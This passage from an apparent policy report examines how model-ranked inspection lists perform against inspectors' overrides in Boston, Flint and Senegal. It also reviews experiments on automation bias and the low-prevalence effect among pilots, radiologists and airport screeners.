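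A newer use of AI, on reactor vessel heads, divides the work differently. An analyst takes about 90 minutes to review the data for one penetration, an opening in the head, according to an estimate in EPRI Journal (2025). AI now screens the data first and marks areas for experts to examine, which EPRI says cut the review from four days to about four hours in one field trial. The experts make the final decisions, as ASNT, the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, emphasises. But if two experts look only at the marked areas, both will miss whatever the AI missed, so the second expert adds much less protection than a second analyst does in a steam generator inspection.

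### Who sets the threshold

Choosing a threshold for inspection also means deciding whose losses count. Suppose an inspection costs $500, and a burst main costs the utility $2,000 and the neighbours $3,000. A utility that counts both losses will inspect at a 10 percent chance of a defect. If it counts only its own, the threshold rises to 25 percent, and crews skip every main with a chance between the two. The modeller who built the software has no authority to make that choice, and the crew has a schedule to meet. The choice belongs with somebody who also answers to the neighbours, such as a regulator or an elected council.

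Regulators often leave much of the detail to industry. All American nuclear utilities have adopted a common framework for managing steam generators, and its detailed requirements are in EPRI's guidelines, according to EPRI (2025). In October 2025 EPRI sent the ninth revision of its examination guidelines to the NRC for information and asked the agency to withhold information in it from the public. The revision may have changed the test requirements described above, and outsiders may not be able to find out. By contrast, the Federal Railroad Administration set out in a public decision the defect rates that end a railroad's reduced track inspection schedule.

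Whoever sets a threshold also has to revise it, because repair costs and defect rates change. The organisation should set the revision dates in advance and record each change and the reason for it. Otherwise a supervisor who is short of staff can raise the threshold from 10 to 20 percent in a busy week. Crews will then visit only the riskier points, so the hit rate will rise and the supervisor will appear to have improved the programme, even though more defects go unfound. The randomly chosen inspections would eventually reveal the change, since they would include some of the points that crews no longer visit.

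### What publication does to the people inspected

Unlike water mains, restaurant owners and taxpayers respond to a published rule. If a tax authority announces that it audits firms with sales above $1 million, some firms will report $990,000. Keeping the rule secret makes this harder, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes like the one Singh and colleagues found in Chicago's model.

Secrecy may not make people more honest. In a laboratory experiment, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, had participants privately see a random number and report it, with higher reports earning more money. A person or a machine might check the report, and anyone caught lying paid a substantial penalty. When participants knew how the checking worked, they cheated about as much with a machine as with a person. When the process was unclear, they cheated significantly more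 with the machine. They also cheated more with a machine when its process was unclear than when it was transparent. Fewer people exaggerated a little, and more were either completely honest or claimed the maximum.

This gives a tax authority a reason to explain how its checks work, but only a weak reason to publish every warning sign. The experiment used a single abstract task, and unlike firms, its participants couldn't rearrange their affairs to avoid being checked. A tax authority might publish its general criteria, the share of checks it selects at random and how to contest a finding, but keep the exact weights secret.

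Announcing the random share can also deter fraud. Without a lottery, a firm that knows the model won't flag it has no reason to fear an audit. If the authority audits 2 percent of unflagged firms at random and the penalty is $20,000, cheating costs an unflagged firm $400 on average. That will deter only small frauds, but it requires no visits beyond those already planned for the lottery.

Some criteria are also safe to publish in full, because the only practical way to avoid the flag is to do what the inspectorate wants. For example, a restaurant that learns that a warm refrigerator leads to a visit may repair it. A sales threshold is less safe to publish, because a firm that learns that $1 million in sales leads to an audit may split itself into two firms.

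## Do inspectors' overrides improve the choice of points?

Field evidence is mixed on whether inspectors find more defects when they override a model's choices. The best of it comes from restaurants in Boston, lead pipes in Flint, Michigan, and tax audits in Senegal. In Boston and Flint, people who departed from the model's choices probably found less than if they had followed them. In Senegal, tax inspectors who chose their own cases did better than an algorithm.

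In an ideal test, inspectors would visit every point they wanted to drop and every point they wanted to add, then compare the results. Nobody did this in any of the three places, so each comparison depends on assumptions about points that no one visited.

### Boston's shuffled lists

Boston's health department wanted to inspect every restaurant at least twice a year, but its inspectors had time for only about 40 percent of them. In February and March 2016, the city compared three ways of choosing which to visit. Inspectors ranked the restaurants in their own districts in the order they planned to visit them. A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of violations at past inspections. A more complex algorithm, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees), also used reviews, ratings and business details from Yelp.

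The city's data team took the top restaurants from each ranking, removed duplicates and shuffled the rest into one list per inspector. Inspectors received a new list about every two weeks, with a request to work through it in order. They knew the data team had added restaurants to their own picks, but the department did not tell them that an algorithm had chosen the additions.

Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* that both algorithms predicted violations much better than the inspectors did. Inspectors often overrode the algorithms, partly to serve other aims of the department, but this did not improve the outcome. More detailed figures come from an earlier draft with the same title, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, and may differ slightly from the published ones. In the table, a restaurant scores 1 point for each minor violation,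 2 for each critical one and 5 for each one that could cause foodborne illness.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average score when inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one of the three | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

Restaurants picked by an algorithm scored over 70 percent higher than those picked by an inspector. The gap is about 60 percent if restaurants chosen by both an inspector and one algorithm count as the inspector's picks, and the figure in the draft's summary is over 50 percent. Yet inspectors were only about half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks as their own.

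The complex algorithm did barely better than the simple one. The sample was too small to rule out a difference of about four points either way, but a department with only a spreadsheet of past violations could reasonably start with the simple algorithm.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much the overrides lowered the average score. The 280 inspections it covers had an average score of about 9.2. If inspectors had worked down the shuffled lists in order, they would have visited each kind of restaurant in proportion to its share of the lists, and the average would have been about 10.3, or 12 percent higher. If they had visited only restaurants that at least one algorithm had picked, the average would have been about 13.

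These estimates assume that the restaurants nobody visited were as dirty as the visited ones in the same row, which may not be true. Inspectors who knew which of the algorithm's picks were dirty could have visited those and skipped the rest. Their overrides would then have been good decisions, and the scores from their visits would overstate how well the algorithm chose. For example, if the complex algorithm's unvisited picks would have scored 5 on average, all its picks together would have averaged about 6.8, the same as the restaurants that inspectors visited from their own lists.

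Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors had favoured restaurants near the top of the algorithms' rankings, and found no sign of it. This check can't detect knowledge that the algorithms lacked. But if inspectors knew these restaurants were so dirty, it is odd that they left them out of their own top 20. The inspectors' rankings may have reflected other aims, though, since the city had asked for the order in which they intended to visit, not for predictions of violations.

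### What else Boston's inspectors might have been doing

When city staff asked inspectors why they had departed from the lists, the most common answer was distance. The records don't support this well, because inspectors often drove to a restaurant farther away than an unvisited one that the algorithm had picked.

Inspectors' picks had gone an average of 181 days without an inspection, compared with 165 for the simple algorithm's picks and 153 for the complex one's, but the differences could be due to chance. The inspectors' picks did not have more of the most serious violations and were not clearly more popular with customers.

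Glaeser and colleagues suspect that inspectors relied on rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with older businesses, chains, seafood and cheap restaurants. The businesses inspectors picked had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 years for the simple algorithm's picks and 1.7 years for the complex algorithm's. Such a rule may have helped when inspectors had nothing better, but it makes the choices worse when it replaces a more accurate ranking.

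Fairness was one possible reason to depart from the lists. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), a still earlier draft by the same researchers, reports that both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to choose restaurants serving ethnic cuisines. Some inspection departments are sensitive about this imbalance. There is no evidence that Boston's inspectors were correcting for it, and a rule applied to all the lists, like the one Singh and colleagues simulated for Chicago, would limit it more reliably.

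Inspectors in the pilot completed only 361 of the 1,042 inspections on their lists, and halfway through, the city began refilling the lists with restaurants left over from earlier lists. The algorithms' advantage also appeared in the first two periods, before that change. Each inspector's list mixed her own picks with the algorithms', so differences in strictness between inspectors, which distorted Chicago's model, are less of a concern here.

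Boston continued to explore targeting for a few years and then returned to its old system. Other cities have been just as reluctant to limit inspectors' choices. Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 departments and found that all of them, including those that had tried using data to set priorities, gave inspectors considerable authority over where to inspect.

The draft, which covers 29 of these interviews, gives some of the reasons. One manager said that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections as the season approaches, and that software might not account for this. The point is sensible, but the baseball calendar is public and easy to add to a model. At another department, 14 of the 36 inspectors never used the algorithm's recommendations, and only four used them every week. The department said the recommendations identified more violations than its inspectors did, so it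 gained less from them than it could have.

### Flint's lead pipes

In Flint, a contractor set aside the model altogether. The city had changed its water source in 2014 without properly treating the new water, and lead from old service lines (the pipes that connect homes to the main) got into the drinking water. Flint had to replace those lines but did not know where they were. Its records were old maps and more than 100,000 handwritten index cards. The records suggested that about 40 percent of an early group of 171 homes would have lead, but crews found it at 165.

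Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) built a model, described in *ActiveRemediation*, that combined these unreliable records with property data, water tests and the results of earlier digs to estimate each home's chance of having a line made of lead or another hazardous material. The system also selected some homes for inspection to reduce the model's uncertainty, and it updated its estimates as results came in.

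Eric Schwartz, one of the model's builders, said in Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues* that early on, 80 to 82 of every 100 homes where crews went to replace a line needed the replacement. The share was lower in a broader count, at 68 percent. By September 2017, the programme had identified the pipe material at 6,506 homes and replaced 4,419 hazardous lines.

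In 2018 the city handed the programme to an international engineering firm, which had the model's predictions but followed its own priorities. In *Getting the Lead Out*, Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020) used public excavation records to calculate that the firm's hit rate for the year was 15 percent. They compared the five voting precincts where the firm dug most with the five where the model predicted the most lead.

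| Precinct | Digs in 2018 | Hit rate the model expected | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Most digs* | | | |
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |
| *Highest predictions* | | | |
| 31 | 0 | 93% | none |
| 27 | 6 | 91% | 100% |
| 40 | 0 | 89% | none |
| 39 | 10 | 85% | 87% |
| 28 | 58 | 84% | 100% |

In the first group, the firm dug 1,565 times and found about 130 hazardous lines. In the second, it dug only 74 times and found one nearly every time. The model's probabilities implied about 300 hazardous lines from the digs in the first group, more than twice as many as the firm found. But the model ranked the precincts well enough to show that the firm was digging in the wrong places.

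### What the digs cost

A contractor in Flint received $5,000 for replacing a line and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace. If *r* is the hit rate, crews need *N*/*r* digs to find *N* hazardous lines, and *N*(1/*r* − 1) of those digs find none. The total cost is therefore

*C* = 5,000*N* + 3,000*N*(1/*r* − 1)

Replacing 100 lines takes about 667 digs and costs $2.2 million at a hit rate of 15 percent, compared with about 143 digs and $0.63 million at 70 percent. Abernethy and colleagues estimate that an unsuccessful dig costs $2,500, which would reduce the $2.2 million to about $1.9 million.

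By the same formula, a better ranking saves the most when the hit rate is low. Raising the rate from 15 to 25 percent would save $800,000 per 100 lines, while raising it from 70 to 80 percent would save only about $54,000. A city that chooses homes poorly can therefore save a lot with even a mediocre model, and a few overrides would add little to the costs of a city that already has a good one.

Webb and colleagues built the model, so they had an interest in the result. They also compared different years, and a hit rate can fall over time simply because crews have already dealt with the easiest homes. But that can't explain why the firm dug 417 times in precinct 8 and never in precinct 31. The hit rate also rose nearly to its earlier level when the city returned to the model in 2019 after a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

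The city had concerns besides hit rate. After crews exposed only part of some pipes and wrongly identified them as all copper, Mayor Karen Weaver announced that she wanted them to excavate and check every service line in Flint. A family in a precinct with little lead may also want proof that its own pipe is safe, and a predicted 5 percent chance of lead doesn't provide it.

If the city is going to dig at every home anyway, the digs that find copper are not wasted, and most of the savings in the formula disappear. The order still affects how long people live with lead pipes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 homes have hazardous lines and crews can check 100 homes a month. Families with hazardous lines would wait an average of one month for a crew with a perfect ranking, compared with five months with a random order.

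Schwartz supported the mayor's plan and made a similar argument for using the model in the meantime. Wanting to check every line is a good reason to dig in precinct 8 eventually, but not first.

### Senegal's tax audits

Inspectors chose all of Senegal's tax audits until 2018, when the tax administration began using a risk-scoring algorithm to choose some of them. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment. For full audits, in which a team visits the firm, each tax unit chose half the cases and the algorithm chose the other half. For desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, each inspector chose 45 percent of her cases, the algorithm chose 45 percent, and the remaining 10 percent were drawn by lottery.

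The algorithm checked for tax returns that disagreed with outside records, such as customs data or government payments to the firm, and for returns that looked unusual compared with those of similar firms. The researchers used an explicit formula instead of machine learning because they wanted inspectors to understand it and because there were few past audit results to train a model on.

The reported results have changed a great deal between versions of the study.

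| Version | Chance that an algorithm-selected audit went ahead | Evasion detected by the algorithm's audits |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 working paper | 4 points less likely to start | Similar to inspectors' audits |
| 2025 discussion paper | 18 points lower | 89% less |
| Revised paper | 17 points lower | 47% less |

The 2022 version is somewhat inconsistent. Its abstract reports that inspectors' cases led to larger fines in absolute terms, while its introduction describes the required payments as statistically equivalent. A later abstract by Brockmeyer still reports similar amounts of evasion and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff.

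The 89 percent figure appears in the Centre for Economic Policy Research discussion paper *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (2025) and in one listing of the World Bank version. The World Bank abstract in another listing gives 47 percent. The lower figure is the latest, since it also appears in the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026). World Bank staff reran the code for that package and reproduced the results. They checked the calculations but not whether the comparison was fair. Outsiders can't easily repeat the check because most of the tax data are confidential.

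The researchers do not explain the change in either abstract or in the README for the replication files. Until they do, 47 percent is the figure to use, but with caution. The 2025 versions consistently report that inspectors' cases detected more evasion and that the algorithm's audits were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

### How much of the gap is better judgement?

Inspectors in Senegal may have found more evasion partly because they chose bigger firms. In the 2022 version, the firms they selected reported revenues 50 to 80 percent larger than those the algorithm selected. If both groups hid the same share of their revenue, an audit of one of the algorithm's firms would uncover 33 to 44 percent less money. An authority that wants to recover more money could therefore set the algorithm to favour large firms, without needing inspectors' private knowledge. It is unclear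 from the abstract with the 47 percent figure whether the comparison adjusts for firm size.

Another part of the gap may come from audits that never happened. Suppose inspectors audit 60 of every 100 cases they chose themselves, but only 43 of every 100 that the algorithm chose, a difference of 17 points. Even if every completed audit found the same amount, the algorithm's cases would produce 28 percent less in total. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the 47 percent includes audits that never happened.

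Inspectors may have had good reasons to skip those cases, such as knowing that a firm had closed. But Brockmeyer reports that recorded differences between the cases can't explain why inspectors carried out a smaller share of the algorithm's cases. In the 2022 version, inspectors' reluctance was stronger for full audits, which take much more work than desk audits.

The inspectors probably had some useful knowledge as well. According to the 2022 version, among audits that started, the ones they chose were five percentage points more likely to uncover evasion. Bachas and colleagues consider their later results consistent with inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have increased detected evasion only moderately.

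### Why the model did better in some places

The Senegal experiment gives the clearest evidence that data quality matters, because it compares firms within one country and under one formula. The algorithm was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion at firms for which it had outside records, and less likely at other firms. Only about 28 percent of taxpayers had such records. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019), in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, had listed the role of outside information among the trial's questions when they registered it, so they did not just notice this pattern afterwards.

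Boston's algorithms learned from about nine years of inspections. Flint began with bad records, but each dig showed what a pipe was made of. Tax audits are less conclusive, because firms that evade tax try to hide it, and an audit that finds nothing may have missed the evasion.

Inspectors also differed in how well they knew what they were inspecting. Senegal's tax inspectors could draw on what Bachas (2018), in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, calls "soft info", which doesn't appear in the files. He also warns that discretion risks misjudgement, bias and corruption. Boston moved its inspectors to a new district every two years to keep them from getting too close to owners. They reached fewer than half the restaurants, so they had little chance to get to know many of them. In Flint the pipes were underground, and the firm had only just taken over the programme.

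However, officials in Senegal don't always have better knowledge. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied another use of algorithms in the country's tax system. They attribute the gaps in performance to officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with taxpayers, and consider algorithms a promising way to bring more people into the tax system. They also found that taxpayers who owed the same amount didn't mind whether an algorithm had made the decision.

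A tax authority with good data may benefit from a model even if it replaces few of its inspectors' choices. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, uses Italian tax returns and audits of sole proprietors to estimate that replacing the least promising 10 percent of audits with an algorithm's choices could raise detected evasion by as much as 38 percent. Here the inspectors make the list and the model overrides its weakest entries, which reverses the usual arrangement. But the estimate comes from past records, not a field trial. If Italian inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's cases, as Senegalese inspectors did, the gain would be smaller.

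### Getting inspectors to act on the list

A model's ranking is useful only if somebody carries out the inspections. For a randomly chosen set of Senegal's desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors a summary of the main risks and the outside data on the firm. According to the 2022 version, this information did not significantly increase the amount of evasion found, but it made inspectors more likely to start the audit. Inspectors may be more willing to start an audit when they can see why the firm is on their list.

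Letting inspectors choose some points themselves may also make them work harder. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which an organisation wants a person to put effort into learning which option is best. She has more reason to do so if she will make the decision, so the organisation may do better by giving her the authority even when an AI's choices would fit its aims more closely.

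This could justify a few reserved slots in a place like Boston, even if inspectors' picks are worse than the algorithm's on average. It also complicates the results from Senegal, where inspectors could put more effort into cases they had chosen themselves, and that extra effort would look like better selection. An authority could separate effort from selection by having a different inspector carry out each audit, without telling her who had chosen the case.

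### When overrides are likely to help

Overrides are most likely to help where the model has little data about a point and the inspector knows it first-hand. A tax authority like Senegal's could let the algorithm choose among firms with outside records and let inspectors choose among the rest. It would need to test this division first, because the evidence for it comes from the 2022 version of the study, and the study's main results have since changed.

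The case for overrides is much weaker where inspectors rarely see the same points twice and the model learns quickly from reliable results, as in Flint. In such settings, an inspector should drop a point near the top of the list only because of a fact as decisive as Meehl's broken leg. General experience of older restaurants or certain neighbourhoods isn't enough, since the model can usually learn from the same pattern.

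Some people may also be much better at overriding than others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of American bail decisions, found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. If inspectors differ as much as judges, an average result like Boston's could hide a few inspectors whose changes are worth keeping.

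An inspectorate could look for these people by recording each inspector's overrides and giving more reserved slots to those who do well, but identifying them could take years. Suppose the flagged points that an inspector drops have a 30 percent chance of a violation, and the points she adds have a 40 percent chance. If she makes 30 such changes a year, a 10-point advantage after one year could easily be luck. Distinguishing an advantage of that size from chance would take more than 80 changes, or nearly three years, even if the inspectorate already knew the 30 percent figure exactly.

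## Do reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

The trials in Boston, Flint and Senegal can't show how often reviewers catch a model's mistakes, because nobody knows about the defects that both the model and the people missed. In laboratory experiments, researchers plant the defects and choose which ones the system gets wrong. Reviewers in these experiments have caught from less than a fifth to 60 percent or more of the problems the system missed. The share they caught seems to depend mainly on how easily they could see the problem for themselves.

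### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer's advice. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

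Each student faced 100 events over eight flights. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Kind of event | Number | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid announced nothing | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

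(The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other two rows from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. The extra misses were omission errors. The aided students also made commission errors, following 65 percent of the aid's wrong instructions even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

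Even so, the aided students did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. If students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped being useful once it was wrong about roughly one event in five. The students without the aid did better only on the events where it failed, although the abstract of the 1999 paper states that they outperformed the others. Whether the overall result or the result on those events matters more depends on what the events are. A water utility might accept a few extra missed leaks to find more leaks in total, but a nuclear plant's operators would want to know which cracks they were missing.

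### How flags direct attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and proposed that attention explains why people follow a computer's instruction even when a gauge they know to be accurate contradicts it. They argued that people become complacent about an automated task, meaning they check it less than they should, when they have other work to do by hand at the same time. The joystick needed constant attention, so students had a reason to stop scanning the gauges once they had an aid that usually announced the events.

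Skitka's results only partly fit this explanation. If the students with the aid had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better, but they stayed no closer to the target than those without it and found the task just as difficult. Perhaps they felt that the gauges were no longer their job. Students who agreed afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although some may have been excusing mistakes they knew they had made.

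A flag can also distract a reviewer from a problem elsewhere in the same picture. Software in airport X-ray machines can put a red frame around anything in a bag that might be an explosive. At some airports a screener then decides whether the bag needs a search. The software doesn't look for guns or knives, so screeners have to find those unaided.

CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre that also supplies training software for screeners, describes an experiment with 112 airport screeners. One group saw false frames only on harmless bags, another saw them only on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame, and a third saw both kinds. The second and third groups missed significantly more knives than the first. They had less trouble with guns, probably because guns are larger and vary less in shape.

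The screeners in the second group accepted wrong frames much less often than the first group did and spent about as long on each image, so they weren't simply following the frames. They may have recognised that the frame was wrong and still overlooked the knife.

If the same thing happens with ceramic parts, a false flag on an image could cause a miss as well as waste time. A Sandia operator could correctly decide that the highlighted patch is harmless, then pass the part despite a crack in another corner.

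### Why reviewers dismiss true flags

Skitka's students followed the aid too readily, but airport screeners often don't follow theirs readily enough. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) summarises a 2020 experiment in which Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger gave 122 screeners a simulated baggage check. Some bags held complete bombs, which trained screeners can recognise by their wires, batteries and detonators. Others held bare explosives, which lack these parts and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. The researchers tested three versions of the detection software.

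| Version of the software | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were right | Alarms the screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The share of alarms that screeners accepted was close to the share that were right, but they didn't reliably accept the right ones. With 30 true alarms in every 100, a screener who accepted 28 could in principle have made only two mistakes, but screeners using the first version ignored about half of its true alarms on bare explosives. They accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't choosing at random, but they couldn't tell the two apart well enough.

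Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people begin to dismiss true alarms after many false ones. As a result, the screeners and the software together found fewer bare explosives than a search of every flagged bag would have found. But searching every flagged bag would have been slow, because the first version flagged a fifth of all harmless bags. The screeners cleared most of these and sent about as many harmless bags for a search as the screeners who used the other two versions.

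At a real checkpoint, a much smaller share of alarms is correct. According to CASRA, only 1 to 2 percent of the X-ray images that screeners see contain explosives, and nearly all of those are tests. For the first version of the software, the hit-rate formula from the report's first worked example then puts the share of correct alarms at 4 to 8 percent, rather than 30 percent. If screeners still accepted about as many alarms as were correct, they would dismiss more than nine in ten.

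Better software doesn't solve this by itself. In 2021, airports and manufacturers reported that computed tomography scanners, which build a three-dimensional image, might soon have false alarm rates below 5 percent. If such a scanner flags 80 percent of explosives and 5 percent of harmless bags, and 1 percent of images contain explosives, about 14 percent of its alarms will be correct. A screener will still learn from experience that an alarm is usually false.

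### How one reviewer can make both errors

The same inspectors can trust the model both too much and too little. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), professional screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives hidden inside laptops and other electrical devices. One of three groups worked without detection software. The other two had it, and saw the devices either in separate trays or packed inside bags, where they are harder to inspect.

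Each screener judged 384 images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Sixteen images contained bombs. The software flagged 12 of these and missed four. It also flagged 34 images without bombs.

| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged bombs that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| False alarms that screeners accepted | 13% | 8% |

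The screeners may have missed bombs in both flagged and unflagged images because they cleared any image in which they saw nothing suspicious. That habit could make them seem to distrust the software when it flagged something and trust it when it didn't. Clearing such an image would usually have been right, flagged or not, because only 12 of the 46 flagged images (26 percent) and four of the 338 unflagged images (about 1 percent) had a bomb. The habit would also explain why both errors became more common when the devices were inside bags, because screeners had to guess more often.

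At these rates, screeners found between eight and nine of the 16 bombs in trays and about six of those in bags. Searching every flagged bag would have found 12. For devices in trays, screeners avoided about 30 unnecessary searches by dismissing alarms, but they also let about five bombs through.

No airport would accept that trade if one image in 24 had a bomb, as in this experiment, but real bombs are extremely rare. If one bag in a million had a bomb and screeners behaved the same way, they would avoid about 250,000 searches for every flagged bomb they let through. An airport might still prefer to do the searches, but to decide, it would need estimates of how rare bombs are and how much a search costs, as well as the experiment's error rates.

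Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unflagged bombs to over-reliance on the software. The high miss rates don't prove this, because a bomb inside a laptop is hard to see with or without software. The best evidence would be a comparison with how often screeners without the software missed the same four bombs, as in Skitka's experiment. There were also only four of these bombs, and any of them could have been unusually well hidden. When devices were in trays, screeners with the software found more bombs overall than those without it.

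People do much better when they can recognise the target. In the 2025 experiment, the software flagged 75 percent of the bombs, but screeners found more than 90 percent. Even if they accepted every true alarm, they must have found at least 60 percent of the bombs the software missed (15 of every 25). When the bombs were hidden in electronics, by contrast, screeners had found 40 percent of the unflagged ones in trays and 18 percent in bags.

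Asking inspectors how much they trust the model is unlikely to reveal which errors they make. Huegli and colleagues gave the screeners a 12-question survey about their trust in the software, and the answers were not significantly related to how often they accepted alarms or cleared unflagged images. In the 2025 experiment, the three groups gave similar trust ratings but responded differently to wrong alarms. A manager would learn more by planting known defects and keeping separate counts, for each inspector, of correct flags dismissed and unflagged defects missed.

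### When defects are rare

Inspectors spend most of their time looking at things that have no defects. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability*, a paper about non-destructive testing, describes the work as tedious and repetitive for this reason, although inspectors must stay constantly alert. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers now call this the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it in 2005.

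This can happen even if the inspector's eyesight and effort don't change. Suppose a faint mark is ten times as common on cracked parts as on sound ones. If half the parts in a batch are cracked, a marked part has a 91 percent chance of being cracked. If one part in 1,000 is cracked, the chance is only 1 percent. An inspector who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should reject the marked part from the first batch and pass the one from the second. She will then miss every crack in the second batch that shows only as a faint mark.

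The inspector should reject the marked part from the second batch only if passing a cracked part is at least 100 times as bad as scrapping a sound one. That may well be true in a weapons laboratory. But if she scraps 100 sound parts for every cracked one, she will get complaints about the waste long before anyone learns of a crack she missed.

An inspector may also stop searching sooner when she rarely finds anything. Airports try to limit the effect of rarity by adding pictures of weapons and bombs to the X-ray images of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain that many countries require this, and that airports also use the added pictures to identify screeners who miss too many of them. Counting these pictures and undercover tests, about 2 to 4 percent of X-ray images contain a prohibited item.

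A model's flags change how common defects are among the points that people review. In the report's first worked example, about one in six or seven flagged points was defective, compared with only one in 940 unflagged points. The low-prevalence effect should therefore be weaker when people review flagged points and much stronger when they check unflagged ones.

A better model makes the second task even harder. If the model in the example flagged 99 of the 100 defective points instead of 90, without flagging any more sound ones, only one in about 9,400 unflagged points would be defective. An operator might check unflagged points for months without finding a crack, and would be poorly prepared to spot one when it appeared.

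A model that misses fewer defects can be safer overall even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of its misses. Suppose one model misses 25 of 100 defects and its reviewers catch 40 percent of those, so 15 get through. A second model misses only five, and its reviewers have become so used to finding nothing that they catch 10 percent, so four or five get through. But a factory that replaces the first model with the second can't assume that its reviewers will still catch 40 percent of the misses.

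### Experience, training and warnings

Experience only partly protects reviewers against a model's mistakes. In a mammography experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed wrong AI suggestions to radiologists at three levels of experience. The suggestions made all three groups significantly less accurate, and the less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. Mosier and colleagues, by contrast, found that more experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors.

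The two results don't necessarily conflict. The radiologists were shown a wrong suggestion, and an expert knows more that might contradict it. The pilots failed to notice something the system hadn't announced, and years of working with a system that rarely misses anything may teach people to stop looking. If so, a factory's senior inspectors could be the best at rejecting false flags but no better than their colleagues at finding unflagged cracks. This is a guess based on two other professions, and a factory would need to test it on its own staff.

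Knowing the correct rule isn't enough to catch a mistake either. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the cockpit's alert system falsely reported a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message wasn't enough evidence of a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The article doesn't give the number of pilots, and the trials had no comparison group without the alert system.

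Overestimating the system does not fully explain why people miss its mistakes. Skitka's students thought the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but this may only mean that students who checked the gauges noticed more of its mistakes. The screeners in the 2022 experiment knew the software's error rates and had practised on 56 images, with feedback after each one. They still dismissed many true alarms and missed most of the unflagged bombs.

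More specific training can reduce one kind of error. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs, on a similar simulated flight. Some learned during training that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| What the students learned | Wrong instructions they followed |
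|---|---|
| They could check | 64% |
| They must check | 55% |
| They must check, and how people go wrong | 43% |

Only the third group did significantly better than the others. None of the training reduced omission errors, which occurred in an average of 31 percent of the unannounced events. Neither a second person nor an on-screen reminder to verify reduced either kind of error.

One possible reason is that a wrong instruction reminds people of their training, while nothing reminds them when the aid fails to announce an event. An inspectorate that teaches its staff about automation bias might therefore accept fewer wrong flags but overlook just as many defects. Even the students with the best training followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, and they were tested in the same session, while the lesson was fresh.

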